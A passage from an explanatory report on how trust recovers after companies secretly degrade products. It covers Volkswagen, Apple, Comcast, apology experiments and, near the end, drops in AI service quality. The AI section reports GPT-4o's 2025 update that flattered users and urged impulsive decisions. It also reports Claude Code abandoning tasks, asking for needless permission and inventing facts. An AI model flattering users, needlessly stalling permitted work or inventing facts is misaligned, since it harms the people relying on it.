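| Ater and Yoseph, Israel | Diesels with the defeat device | Asking prices 6 per cent lower | 18 per cent fewer sales |
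| Che and colleagues, United States | Cars without the defeat device | Sale prices 14 per cent lower for diesels and 9 per cent lower for petrol cars | Little change in cars listed or in bidders |

The studies all found that prices fell, though the German fall of €611 was small, at less than 4 per cent of the average advertised price of about €16,700. Their results on volumes seem to conflict, but the German data cover adverts rather than sales. More owners may have wanted to sell while fewer people wanted to buy, and the German adverts did stay online slightly longer after the scandal, particularly those for Volkswagens.

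In Israel, the average asking price of the affected Volkswagens fell by 14.8 per cent from one year to the next, and that of other diesels by 3.7 per cent, a gap of 11 percentage points. Much of this gap came from differences in the mix of cars. When Ater and Yoseph allowed for age, mileage, previous owners and similar details, it shrank to 6 per cent. Their estimate is based on asking prices in a small market, where about 240 affected cars changed hands each month.

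Nearly all of the drop in Israeli sales came from private owners. Their sales fell by 31 per cent relative to those of companies, dealers and leasing firms, which hardly changed. Ater and Yoseph think that buyers could no longer tell a sound Volkswagen from a bad one and so offered less for all of them. Owners who knew that their car ran well preferred to keep it, whereas businesses could reassure buyers with a warranty. The two economists also mention a more mundane explanation, that a private owner can keep driving an unsold car while a leasing firm has to store it.

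The German study needs the most caution. Strittmatter and Lechner had only 24 days of adverts from before the scandal, and their estimates vary widely. In the fourth month, the same method produced a price rise of €1,242 for older Volkswagen diesels and €2,653 for the newest ones, neither of which had the device. Strittmatter and Lechner suggest that dealers may have marked up the newest diesels to steer customers back towards those with the device. But a €500 fall for cars with the device is not very convincing when prices for cars without it changed by more than €1,000.

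The eBay data are better in this respect because they record what people paid. The winner of an eBay auction pays roughly the second-highest bid, so bidders gain little by offering less than the car is worth to them. Che and colleagues also tested their method by pretending that the scandal had broken months earlier, and then that another company, such as Ford or Mercedes-Benz, had been responsible. They found no effect in either test. Using a different statistical method, they estimated that prices fell by about 10 per cent for older petrol Volkswagens and 5 per cent for newer ones. The main weakness is that the average car was almost 11 years old and had covered nearly 109,000 miles, and people who bid for such cars may not think like people who buy new ones.

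### Distrust or fear of a bad buy

A lower price for a car with the defeat device is weak evidence of lost trust, because the owner also had to take the car to a garage for a repair that could shorten the life of the particulate filter and the catalytic converter. Volkswagen did not necessarily cover the extra maintenance afterwards.

Resale losses are also hard to attribute to distrust of Volkswagen. Clean Energy Wire, summarising an article in *manager magazin*, reports that German dealers were taking back leased diesels worth up to 30 per cent less than when the contracts started, and that the losses contributed to some bankruptcies. But any car loses value during a lease, and German cities were considering bans on older diesels, which gave buyers a reason to pay less whatever they thought of Volkswagen.

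The petrol cars on eBay provide a better test. They had no defeat device, needed no repair and drove exactly as before, yet their prices fell by about 9 per cent. Distrust is the obvious explanation, although bidders who still trusted Volkswagen would also have bid less if they expected the next buyer not to trust it.

In Germany, by contrast, Strittmatter and Lechner found no consistent fall for Volkswagen diesels without the device. German owners could check online from 2 October 2015 whether a particular car was affected, which may have protected the unaffected ones. But the EPA had told Americans just as clearly which models were involved, so better information can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps Germans, who had far more experience of Volkswagens, had less reason to change their opinion of the rest of the range.

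On eBay, the prices of the American diesels that broke the rules did not show a statistically significant larger fall than those of the cars that didn't. Che and colleagues suggest this was because buyers expected Volkswagen to compensate whoever owned an affected car. Owners of petrol Golfs had no such claim and bore the loss themselves. Che and colleagues argue that partly compensating these owners might have helped Volkswagen regain trust sooner. This is plausible, but nobody tried it on a large enough scale to show whether it works.

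The best evidence against a purely financial explanation comes from Taiwan, where tax records separate cars bought for private use from those bought by taxi drivers, leasing firms and transport companies. Kuo and Shu found that new Volkswagen sales to private buyers fell by 23 to 44 per cent, depending on the comparison group and whether they allowed for existing trends. (The top figure is a logarithmic estimate, equivalent to an actual fall of about 36 per cent.) Sales to business buyers did not change measurably. Leasing firms care about repair bills and resale values, so if those had been the main worry, business sales should have fallen too. Private buyers were probably reacting to the dishonesty or the pollution. The study is a working paper, and the version that compares Volkswagen with Taiwanese-built brands covers only eight brands over two years.

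### Opinions of the company, of diesel and of Germany

Surveys and online data can measure opinion more directly than prices do, but they often measure attention instead. After the scandal, Israeli Google searches for "Volkswagen" rose nearly 180 per cent above normal, according to Ater and Yoseph. A month later Mazda recalled more than 70,000 cars in Israel for a minor safety fault, over six times as many as Volkswagen, and searches for "Mazda" rose by 5.7 per cent. The fraud evidently interested people much more than the safety fault did, but searches don't measure trust. Bachmann and colleagues also examined the tone of social media posts, which they took as support for their view that the scandal had damaged the reputation of German carmakers in general.

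Simon Anholt, who publishes an index of how people around the world regard different countries, doubted that the scandal would hurt Germany's overall image. In The Local's *Why scandals won't rock Germany's good image*, he argued that the country's welcome for refugees mattered far more to its image than Volkswagen's faked tests. He was making a prediction and had not measured the effect. His view is compatible with the American sales estimates, since a buyer can admire Germany and still suspect that its carmakers are hiding other things.

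Diesel's own decline was slower and longer-lasting. Germany registered 1.54 million new diesel cars in both 2015 and 2016, then 1.34 million in 2017, according to figures that Strittmatter and Lechner reproduce. New petrol cars rose from 1.61 million in 2015 to 1.99 million in 2017. In Taiwan, diesel's share of private sales began to fall soon after the scandal and was below 2 per cent by 2020. Possible city bans and tighter rules also put people off diesel, so distrust accounts for only part of the decline.

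### Why total sales recovered

Volkswagen's worldwide deliveries fell from 10.1 million vehicles in 2014 to 9.9 million in 2015, then rose to 10.3 million in 2016 and almost 11 million in 2019. A later fall, to 8.3 million in 2022, followed the pandemic and a shortage of computer chips and had little to do with the diesel scandal. Deliveries were about 9 million in 2024.

Where Volkswagen sold its cars largely explains how it could have record sales and a ruined reputation. It sold only about 600,000 vehicles a year in America, about 3.4 per cent of the market, so losing a quarter of those sales would have cut its worldwide total by about 1.5 per cent. China was its largest market, and hardly any passenger cars there run on diesel. The group's Chinese deliveries rose by about 430,000 in 2016, helped by a tax cut on cars with small engines. Its worldwide deliveries rose by only about 380,000,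 so deliveries outside China fell slightly.

Compensation cannot explain much of the recovery. Volkswagen's generous payments went to American owners, who had about one in twenty of the 11 million affected cars. Its worldwide sales had recovered before most of those owners received any money. German owners did not get a group settlement until 2020.

Discounts probably helped Volkswagen keep its customers. In October 2015 it offered existing American customers $2,000 towards a new car. When a company has to cut its prices to keep customers, its loss of reputation lowers its profits even if it sells as many cars as before. The eBay results suggest that this may have happened, as bidders were still willing to buy petrol Volkswagens in about the same numbers, but at 9 per cent less.

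The evidence is mixed on how long the scandal deterred buyers. Private buyers in Taiwan returned after about a year. In Israel, sales of the affected used cars stayed low throughout the year that Ater and Yoseph studied, and asking prices stayed low for most of it. This may be because new Volkswagens sold in 2016 were not among the cars in the scandal, while used diesels from 2012 were, so customers could return to the company and still avoid the affected cars. None of these studies follows buyers for long enough to show whether they had forgotten the deception or had decided that it no longer affected them.

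Some buyers never minded much, because most of the harm from the exhaust fell on other people and they could still get a cheap, economical car. In Strittmatter and Lechner's interpretation of their results, owners who cared about pollution sold their cars to people who cared less. The extra German adverts fit this interpretation, since they were mainly for minivans and sport utility vehicles, which pollute more than smaller cars. However, the extra cars came from professional dealers, and the data do not show why the previous owners had parted with them. Some may have traded in a diesel because they feared that its value would fall further.

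Electric cars came too late to explain the recovery. Volkswagen's first mass-market model designed to be electric, the ID.3, reached customers in 2020, and battery-powered cars made up only about 1 per cent of the group's deliveries in 2019. Electric cars may have improved the company's image later. In a doctoral thesis, Jiao (2025) found that auction prices of used Volkswagens rose by 13.5 per cent after the company announced the investment in zero-emission vehicles, including charging stations, that its American settlement required. The number sold did not change. Jiao concludes that good deeds can raise buyers' opinion of a company even when a court has ordered them. But the same settlement required Volkswagen to buy back or repair hundreds of thousands of diesels, and buyers may have been responding to that as much as to the investment.

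## How phone owners and internet subscribers reacted, and what repairs trust

There is less evidence on trust in Apple and Comcast than on trust in Volkswagen. Internet connections have no resale price for economists to study. Every iPhone of a given model got the same update, so they had no unaffected phones to compare. Most of the evidence comes from company statements, reputation rankings and satisfaction surveys. Psychologists have run better-controlled experiments on apologies and denials, but they used invented scandals.

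### Eleven million batteries

On 2 January 2019, a year after apologising for the slowdown, Apple cut its revenue forecast for the quarter that had just ended to about $84 billion, from the $89 billion to $93 billion it had forecast in November. In *Letter from Tim Cook to Apple investors*, Apple's chief executive, Cook (2019), blamed most of the shortfall on Greater China, where the economy was slowing. Owners in some richer countries had also bought fewer new iPhones than Apple expected, which Cook attributed partly to smaller subsidies from phone companies, price rises caused by the strong dollar, and "significantly reduced pricing for iPhone battery replacements".

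The next day Cook reportedly told staff that Apple had replaced 11 million batteries at the reduced price, compared with one or two million in a normal year. The figure comes from the technology writer John Gruber, who got it from an unnamed source, according to MacRumors (2019). Apple did not immediately reply when Morris (2019) of *Fortune* tried to verify it.

Battery replacements can explain only part of the shortfall. Even if each of the nine or ten million extra replacements had prevented the sale of a $750 phone, Apple would have lost about $7 billion spread over a whole year, and many of those owners would not have bought a new phone that year anyway. Gruber, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tim Cook* (2019), also wondered why Apple's November forecast had not allowed for an offer that was already ten months old. Perhaps the effect appeared only when owners with fresh batteries did not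 buy that autumn's new models. The cheap batteries were also convenient to blame, since the offer had just ended.

The $29 battery replacements suggest that many iPhone owners preferred a new battery to a new phone once they knew what was wrong, as Poole had predicted, although the discount must also have attracted owners whose phones were working well. The replacements are poor evidence of distrust, because these owners were paying Apple and keeping their iPhones.

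BGR, a technology news site, reported that some people thought it strange for Cook's letter to mention the batteries, because doing so could feed the "crazy conspiracy theory" that Apple slows phones to sell new ones. BGR did not measure how many people believed this. The letter did confirm that Apple can lose sales when old phones last longer, which gives it a motive to slow them. But the letter is not evidence that Apple acted on that motive, and even Gutmann, who is suing Apple in Britain, accepts that it did not.

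### Apple's fall in the rankings

Apple fell from 5th to 29th in the Harris Poll's 2018 reputation ranking, while Google fell from 8th to 28th, according to Reisinger (2018), *Apple’s Brand Reputation Rank Plummets as Tesla’s Soars*. Google had not slowed anyone's phone, so Apple's drop is not clear evidence of damage from the battery affair. Apple fell four places more than Google, but even that difference is hard to interpret, because a small change in score can move a company many places where scores are close together.

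Snider (2018), in *USA Today*, mentioned the battery affair but also a wider backlash against technology companies, partly over Russian manipulation of Facebook and YouTube. The backlash doesn't fully explain the rankings either, since Facebook rose from 66th to 51st. John Gerzema, the Harris Poll's chief executive, suggested instead that neither Apple nor Google had released anything very exciting lately.

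The survey's timing also makes the ranking a weak test of how the slowdown affected trust. According to PYMNTS's *Apple And Alphabet Fall In Annual Reputation Quotient Survey*, Harris questioned 25,800 adults between 11 December 2017 and 12 January 2018. Some answered before Apple confirmed the slowdown and others after it apologised, so the result combines the damage to trust with any repair.

Cook cited as evidence of loyalty that the number of Apple devices in use had grown by more than 100 million in a year. But that number also rises when people replace the battery in an old phone and keep using it. His forecast of record revenue in the United States, Italy and South Korea is more informative, because owners or regulators in all three countries had taken action against Apple. The forecast covers all of Apple's products and is a poor measure of trust, but it makes a mass departure of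 customers unlikely.

### Comcast was already unpopular

Comcast's customers disliked the company before the public learned of its forged reset packets. The customer satisfaction index ACSI scored Comcast's television service rather than its internet service, but customers often got both on the same bill. The scores below come from the market research firm Parks Associates (for 2007 and 2008), The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Comcast's customer satisfaction leaps* (2009), the trade publication Cablefax (for 2014) and CNNMoney (2015).

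| Year | Comcast's score out of 100 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 56 | Before the AP's story about BitTorrent |
| 2008 | 54 | A few months after the story |
| 2009 | 59 | After Comcast had agreed to stop the resets |
| 2014 | 60 | During Comcast's attempt to merge with Time Warner Cable |
| 2015 | 54 | No throttling scandal |

The BitTorrent affair may not explain Comcast's two-point drop in customer satisfaction in 2008, and ending the resets may not explain its later five-point gain. Comcast's score fell while the industry's average rose from 62 to 64, according to Next TV's *Satellite Leads in American Customer Satisfaction Index*. But scores also fell that year at two companies that weren't involved in the affair. Charter, another cable company, slipped to 54, and the satellite company Dish lost two points, just as Comcast did.

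The later recovery has other possible causes. In a release by ACSI (2010), Claes Fornell, the index's founder, noted that satisfaction with American companies in general weakened from late 2007 to late 2008 and then improved. Comcast remained near the bottom of its industry. In *Survey says pay TV customer service is at new heights*, Drawbaugh (2010) reported that Verizon and AT&T's new television services led with scores of 73 and 72, while Comcast was among the three companies that lowered the average.

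Comcast's score returned to 54 in 2015, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the resets caused the earlier low. Subscribers had plenty of ordinary complaints by then. Fortune (2014) blamed poor customer service and rising prices, reporting that the price of subscription television had risen by 6 per cent in a year, four times the rate of inflation. The resets affected only people who shared files, and many of them did not know that Comcast was responsible. Any effect on the company's average score was probably too small to separate from the effect of other complaints.

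### Why unhappy subscribers stayed

In 2009 Fornell told The Philadelphia Inquirer that customers stop buying from a company when its score falls into the 40s. But the threshold seems to depend on how many alternatives customers have. The mobile operator Sprint Nextel scored 56 in 2008, two points above Comcast, and was losing customers. Fornell called a score that low "unsustainable in a competitive marketplace" (EE World). Sprint's customers could choose among several national operators, while most places still had only one or two cable and internet providers in 2017 (Fortune).

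Television customers did leave once they had an alternative. In 2015 Fornell said, according to Next TV's *Survey*, that pay-television companies could no longer have discontented customers without losing revenue. In the first quarter of 2017, more than half a million subscribers gave up cable or satellite television, many of them for streaming. But streaming needs a fast internet connection, and households that cancelled cable television often had to keep buying that connection from the same company.

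### Experiments on apology and denial

Surveys cannot show whether Apple would have done worse without an apology or Comcast better with one, but experimenters can test the effect of a response by giving different groups the same accusation and changing only the response. In the best-known study, *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter had heard that the applicant once filed a tax return understating a client's income.

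Some students heard that the applicant had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had acted deliberately, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. An apology generally worked better when she was accused of incompetence, and a denial when she was accused of dishonesty. The difference appeared in how honest she seemed, whether the students would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in how competent she seemed.

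Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. A good piece of work shows that an accountant is capable, so people can forgive one mistake. An honest piece of work proves much less, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them. But one deliberate fraud seems to reveal a person's character, and apologising for it confirms that the person committed it.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Students trusted a guilty applicant less if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised. But when the accusation was dishonesty, a guilty applicant who had denied it scored hardly any worse on most measures than one who had apologised at once. Kim and colleagues considered this irrational and worried that it rewards lying. A separate group of students rated the applicant before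 and after hearing the accusation, and a comparison with their ratings suggested that neither response fully repaired the damage.

Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, ran a similar experiment with a company. They gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles about an invented energy firm accused of deliberately bribing foreign officials. In one version the evidence was weak. In another, a hidden camera had filmed an official taking a bribe from one of the firm's executives. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

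| Evidence | Company's response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to trust the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Apology | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Weak | Denial | 3.59 | 3.14 |
| Strong | Apology | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Strong | Denial | 3.16 | 2.61 |

Fuoli and colleagues had expected the apology to work better than the denial when the evidence was strong. Instead, the denial made the company seem more honest, and the small difference in willingness to trust it was not statistically significant. Students rated the strong evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so many of them may have thought the company could be innocent. They also answered within minutes of reading the articles. Every figure in the table is below the midpoint of the scale, so people still distrusted the company after the denial, though somewhat less than after the apology.

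Fuoli and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments on corporate crises favoured apologies, but that many used accidents such as plane crashes or faulty products, where a company has less to hide and little chance of denying what happened. Some of the apologies also came with an offer to pay the victims' medical bills. In *“Oops, I Did It” or “It Wasn’t Me”*, a study of employers who broke promises to their staff, denial was the only response that failed to improve trust, and full reparation worked best. Employees usually know whether they got a promised promotion, so denial is a poor strategy with them, but a Comcast subscriber whose upload failed knew much less about what had happened.

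### What money adds to an apology

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, which covered 1.5 million Uber customers whose trips had arrived late. Without an apology, these customers spent 5 to 10 per cent less with Uber afterwards than similar customers whose trips had been on time. The researchers emailed some of them an apology, emailed others an apology with a $5 coupon, and sent others nothing.

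Uber's apologies did little without a coupon and occasionally made things worse. An apology with a coupon increased spending, even after subtracting the cost of the coupon, and the benefit was still visible three months later. The same coupon had less effect when Uber sent it at a random time, so the discount alone doesn't explain the increase. Halperin and colleagues argue that an apology must cost the company something to be convincing, because any company can send an email.

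Repeated apologies backfired, particularly if Uber had promised to do better and then delivered another late ride. Apologies also helped less with customers who already knew the service well, so they may help less at a company like Apple, whose customers have often owned several of its phones. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber, and they measured spending, which depends only partly on trust. Uber's customers also knew that their rides were late, whereas companies that secretly throttled their products hid the problem.

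### Why a company is not a job applicant

The experiments with students leave out much of what happens in a real scandal. In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, Gillespie and Dietz (2009) note that a laboratory participant hears one accusation and one reply from someone they know almost nothing about, while people judging a company have their own experience of it, hear from many sources and watch its behaviour for months. They add that blame is harder to assign inside a company, because the managers who respond in public may not know at first what went wrong.

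Gillespie and Dietz propose that companies first acknowledge the problem quickly and express regret, then investigate its causes, then reform whatever allowed it to happen, and finally check whether the reforms worked. An apology that accepts blame can wait for the investigation. Dietz and Gillespie later advised managers to avoid denials where guilt is likely.

Gillespie and Dietz also distinguish repairs that show good character, such as apologies and compensation, from those that limit bad behaviour, such as audits, controls and penalties. After a failure of honesty, they expect controls to matter more, since a dishonest company can apologise as easily as an honest one. They cite Nakayachi and Watabe, who found that consumers saw a company as more trustworthy when it voluntarily accepted monitoring and sanctions. Government-imposed controls should count for less, because the company may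 only be avoiding punishment.

Their framework is mainly theoretical and concerns employees' trust rather than customers'. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, a later case study by Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, supports open investigation and reform, but it covers a single British utility after a fraud and data-manipulation scandal. Still, the longer-term perspective is a useful correction to Fuoli and colleagues' results, which cannot show how a denial affects trust after a year of further evidence.

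### How the three companies responded

In its first statement, Apple explained why slowing the phones was sensible. Psychologists call this a justification. An excuse, by contrast, admits that the outcome was bad but puts the cause outside the speaker's control. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that excuses generally work better. Apple's apology later that month was more skilful. The company expressed regret for poor communication, which sounds like a failure of competence, and denied ever shortening a phone's life to sell another, which would have been a failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues' results support that combination.

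Apple's apology also cost it money. At American prices, $50 off each of 11 million batteries comes to $550 million, more than the maximum Apple could have paid in its American class settlement. (The actual cost was lower, since many owners would never have paid full price.) The battery-health screen and the switch probably did more for trust in the long run, because they let owners check what their phones were doing instead of taking Apple's word for it. Apple promised the screen after owners had sued but before any regulator had penalised it, so the promise was at least partly voluntary. None of this proves that the response worked, because we can't compare it with what would have happened if Apple had stayed silent.

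Comcast's denials may have worked for a while. In August 2007 the only public evidence was one subscriber's packet logs, which most customers could not read, and the Swedish students gave a company in that position the benefit of the doubt. The comparison with the laboratory no longer holds after that, because Comcast kept changing its account as new tests appeared, and the audience that mattered most became the FCC, which had the logs, the AP's tests and staff who understood both. A denial that reassures the public can fail to convince a regulator, and neither Kim nor Fuoli tested an audience of experts.

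Volkswagen's experience was worse for the same reason. The engineers who heard its false explanations could keep testing the cars, so each explanation gave them something new to disprove. Volkswagen then repeated the mistake by issuing a false denial about its larger engines. Gillespie and Dietz note that trust is much harder to repair after a second violation, and Uber's customers reacted badly when the company apologized and the same problem happened again.

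Courts and regulators imposed most of Volkswagen's later remedies, including the independent monitor. According to Gillespie and Dietz's theory, this should have made the remedies less convincing. But Jiao found that used Volkswagens gained value after the company announced its court-ordered investment in clean vehicles, which is some evidence against the theory. Buyers may care more about whether someone is now checking the company than about whether it chose to reform.

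## Unannounced drops in the quality of AI services

Apple had to release a numbered software update to slow an iPhone down, and Poole found the slowdown by comparing one version with the next. An AI service runs on the company's own computers, so the company can change it at any time without changing the name the customer sees. Since 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted that paying customers got worse answers for days or weeks. Most of the known causes were mistakes, but many users suspected throttling.

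### How a service can get worse under the same name

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the company's software adds its own instructions and the earlier conversation, chooses a server, and sets how much computation the model should use. A change at any of six layers can lower the quality of the answer.

| Layer | What it is | How it can make answers worse |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds | An update improves one ability and harms another |
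| Numerical precision | How many digits the computers keep in each calculation | Rounding saves time and memory but can change which word the model picks |
| Routing | The choice of server, and sometimes of model, for each request | The request goes to a badly configured server or a weaker model |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before it answers | The model answers too soon |
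| Hidden instructions | Text that the company adds to the user's message, known as the system prompt | An order to be brief cuts out useful work |
| Conversation memory | The earlier messages and reasoning that accompany each new request | The model forgets what it was doing, and why |

Engineers usually mean the weights when they talk about "the model", so a company can truthfully say it has not changed the model even though its customers are getting worse answers. The software around the model also differs between products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds its own instructions and manages the conversation's memory, while programmers who reach the same model through the API mostly do this themselves. The tool can therefore deteriorate while the API works normally.

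### An early argument about GPT-4

Users began complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse soon after its release. The best-known early test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, the March version got 84 per cent right and the June version 51 per cent.

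Half of the numbers were prime. The June version called almost 99 per cent of them composite, so it scored about 50 per cent. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer and the June version about four, enough for only "No". Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0 per cent. Most of the original gap therefore came from whether the model worked through the problem.

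Critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study showed a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability, since a differently worded request might still get the right answer. Chen and colleagues themselves attributed the change to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions. They also found improvements, such as a rise in the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on the same numbers. The critics were right about what the test could prove, but a business's software could still stop working if GPT-4 no longer answered in the expected way.

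Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because OpenAI offered developers both dated versions at the same time. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT more continuously, asking it the same questions every day or every month. Most of the shifts it recorded on common benchmarks were below 5 per cent, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Claude's three faults in 2025

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers from Claude. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On 17 September, Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three overlapping faults.

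| Fault | When it affected users | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to the wrong servers | From 5 August, with a first fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| A server setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to 12 September at the latest | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

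The first fault at first sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were misdirected. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Far fewer requests were misdirected on other companies' cloud services, with a peak of 0.18 per cent on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

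A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If one request in a hundred fails at random, somebody who sends a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Claude's failures were instead concentrated among certain users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while their colleagues saw nothing unusual. Users would have seen the same pattern if Anthropic had been throttling selected customers.

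The third fault involved numerical precision. Claude writes by giving every possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability and choosing among the most likely. The model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the chips worked in 32-bit numbers and the software converted some steps. As a result, different steps could rank different words first, and the most likely word sometimes dropped out of the list. Anthropic had worked around one symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which could make the same request succeed one time and fail the next.

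Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient. Mike Hearn, a commentator quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company lacked ordinary software tests and was responding with even more evaluations of the model.

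In a status page entry of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults, and said the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This may be fair as an average for the month, but it gave customers little idea of the peak, which Anthropic published eight days later. In both documents, the company denied reducing quality on purpose, for example because of high demand.

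### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained that it abandoned tasks, forgot what it was doing and made careless changes. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes, this time in the tool rather than in the servers that run the model.

| Change | Dates | Did Anthropic tell users? |
|---|---|---|
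| It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes, in a message inside the product |
| A fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Not until it had found the fault |
| A hidden instruction told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April | Apparently not at the time |

Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately because, at the high setting, the newest model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could not change it in Anthropic's desktop app, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Many users said the company had not drawn enough attention to the change, which Anthropic later called "the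 wrong tradeoff". Anthropic notified users, so this was not undisclosed degradation in the way Apple's slowdown was, but users could not tell from a message about a new setting how much worse their own work would get.

The second change was meant to save money and time. If a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier choices. Each request also required more new computation, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

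The hidden instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing its instructions one line at a time, and in one of them the word limits lowered the performance of two models by 3 per cent.

#### The evidence from users

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published the most detailed complaint on 2 April. She had analysed records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 actions and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the number of files Claude read before each edit had fallen from 6.6 to two. A script looked for cases of Claude stopping early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. It found none before 8 March, then about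 ten a day until the end of the month.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo but disputed her conclusion that the model was reasoning less. He said that since February the program had hidden most of the reasoning from users without reducing it (VentureBeat, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to her estimates of how deeply Claude was thinking, but it does not explain why Claude read fewer files, which her records show directly. Her records come from one demanding working environment, so they cannot show how many other customers had the same problem.

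Laurenzo also dated the decline from February, before any of the three changes Anthropic listed as causes in its April account. On 9 February, Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how much to reason about each step. Cherny, posting as bcherny, read five transcripts from another user and wrote that Claude had invented facts on steps where it had done no reasoning, even though the effort setting was high. Anthropic left this problem out of its April account, so its list of causes may be incomplete.

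Other evidence was much weaker. BridgeMind, which tests how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent, but the first figure came from six tasks and the second from thirty. An outside researcher calculated that the score on the six tasks common to both runs had fallen only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). His claim is hard to assess without the underlying data.

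#### Why the tests failed again

The three changes affected different customers on different dates, so together they looked like random variation. The memory fault appeared only in conversations that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many employees were also using a version of Claude Code that customers did not have. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it was given enough of the surrounding software, but Opus 4.6 did not.

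Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version, test every change to its hidden instructions on each model, and introduce risky changes gradually. It also reset every subscriber's usage allowance and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It did not promise to announce each new hidden instruction, as one developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) had asked. The developer argued that it felt deceptive to change the instructions after publishing benchmark scores obtained with the old ones.

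### OpenAI, Google and the unproven complaints

OpenAI has had at least as many episodes, with a wider range of causes. The table includes the accusation that Anthropic weakened Claude on purpose, which is separate from the faults the company admitted.

| When | Complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | An update made ChatGPT flatter its users | Confirmed and withdrawn |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 sent some questions to weaker models | Confirmed as a fault |
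| September 2025 | ChatGPT moved some messages to a different model | Confirmed as deliberate |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, got worse | Partly confirmed: small faults, no large one |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic weakened Claude on purpose | Denied, and unproven |
| February 2026 | Codex answered with an older model | Confirmed |
| April 2026 | Google and OpenAI deliberately weakened Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 | Unproven |
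| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 got worse in Codex | Confirmed, causes unpublished |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra requests went to weaker models | Unproven |

The flattery episode came from a change to the model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it agree too readily, encourage anger and urge people into impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. The update did well in the usual tests, and the small group of customers who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

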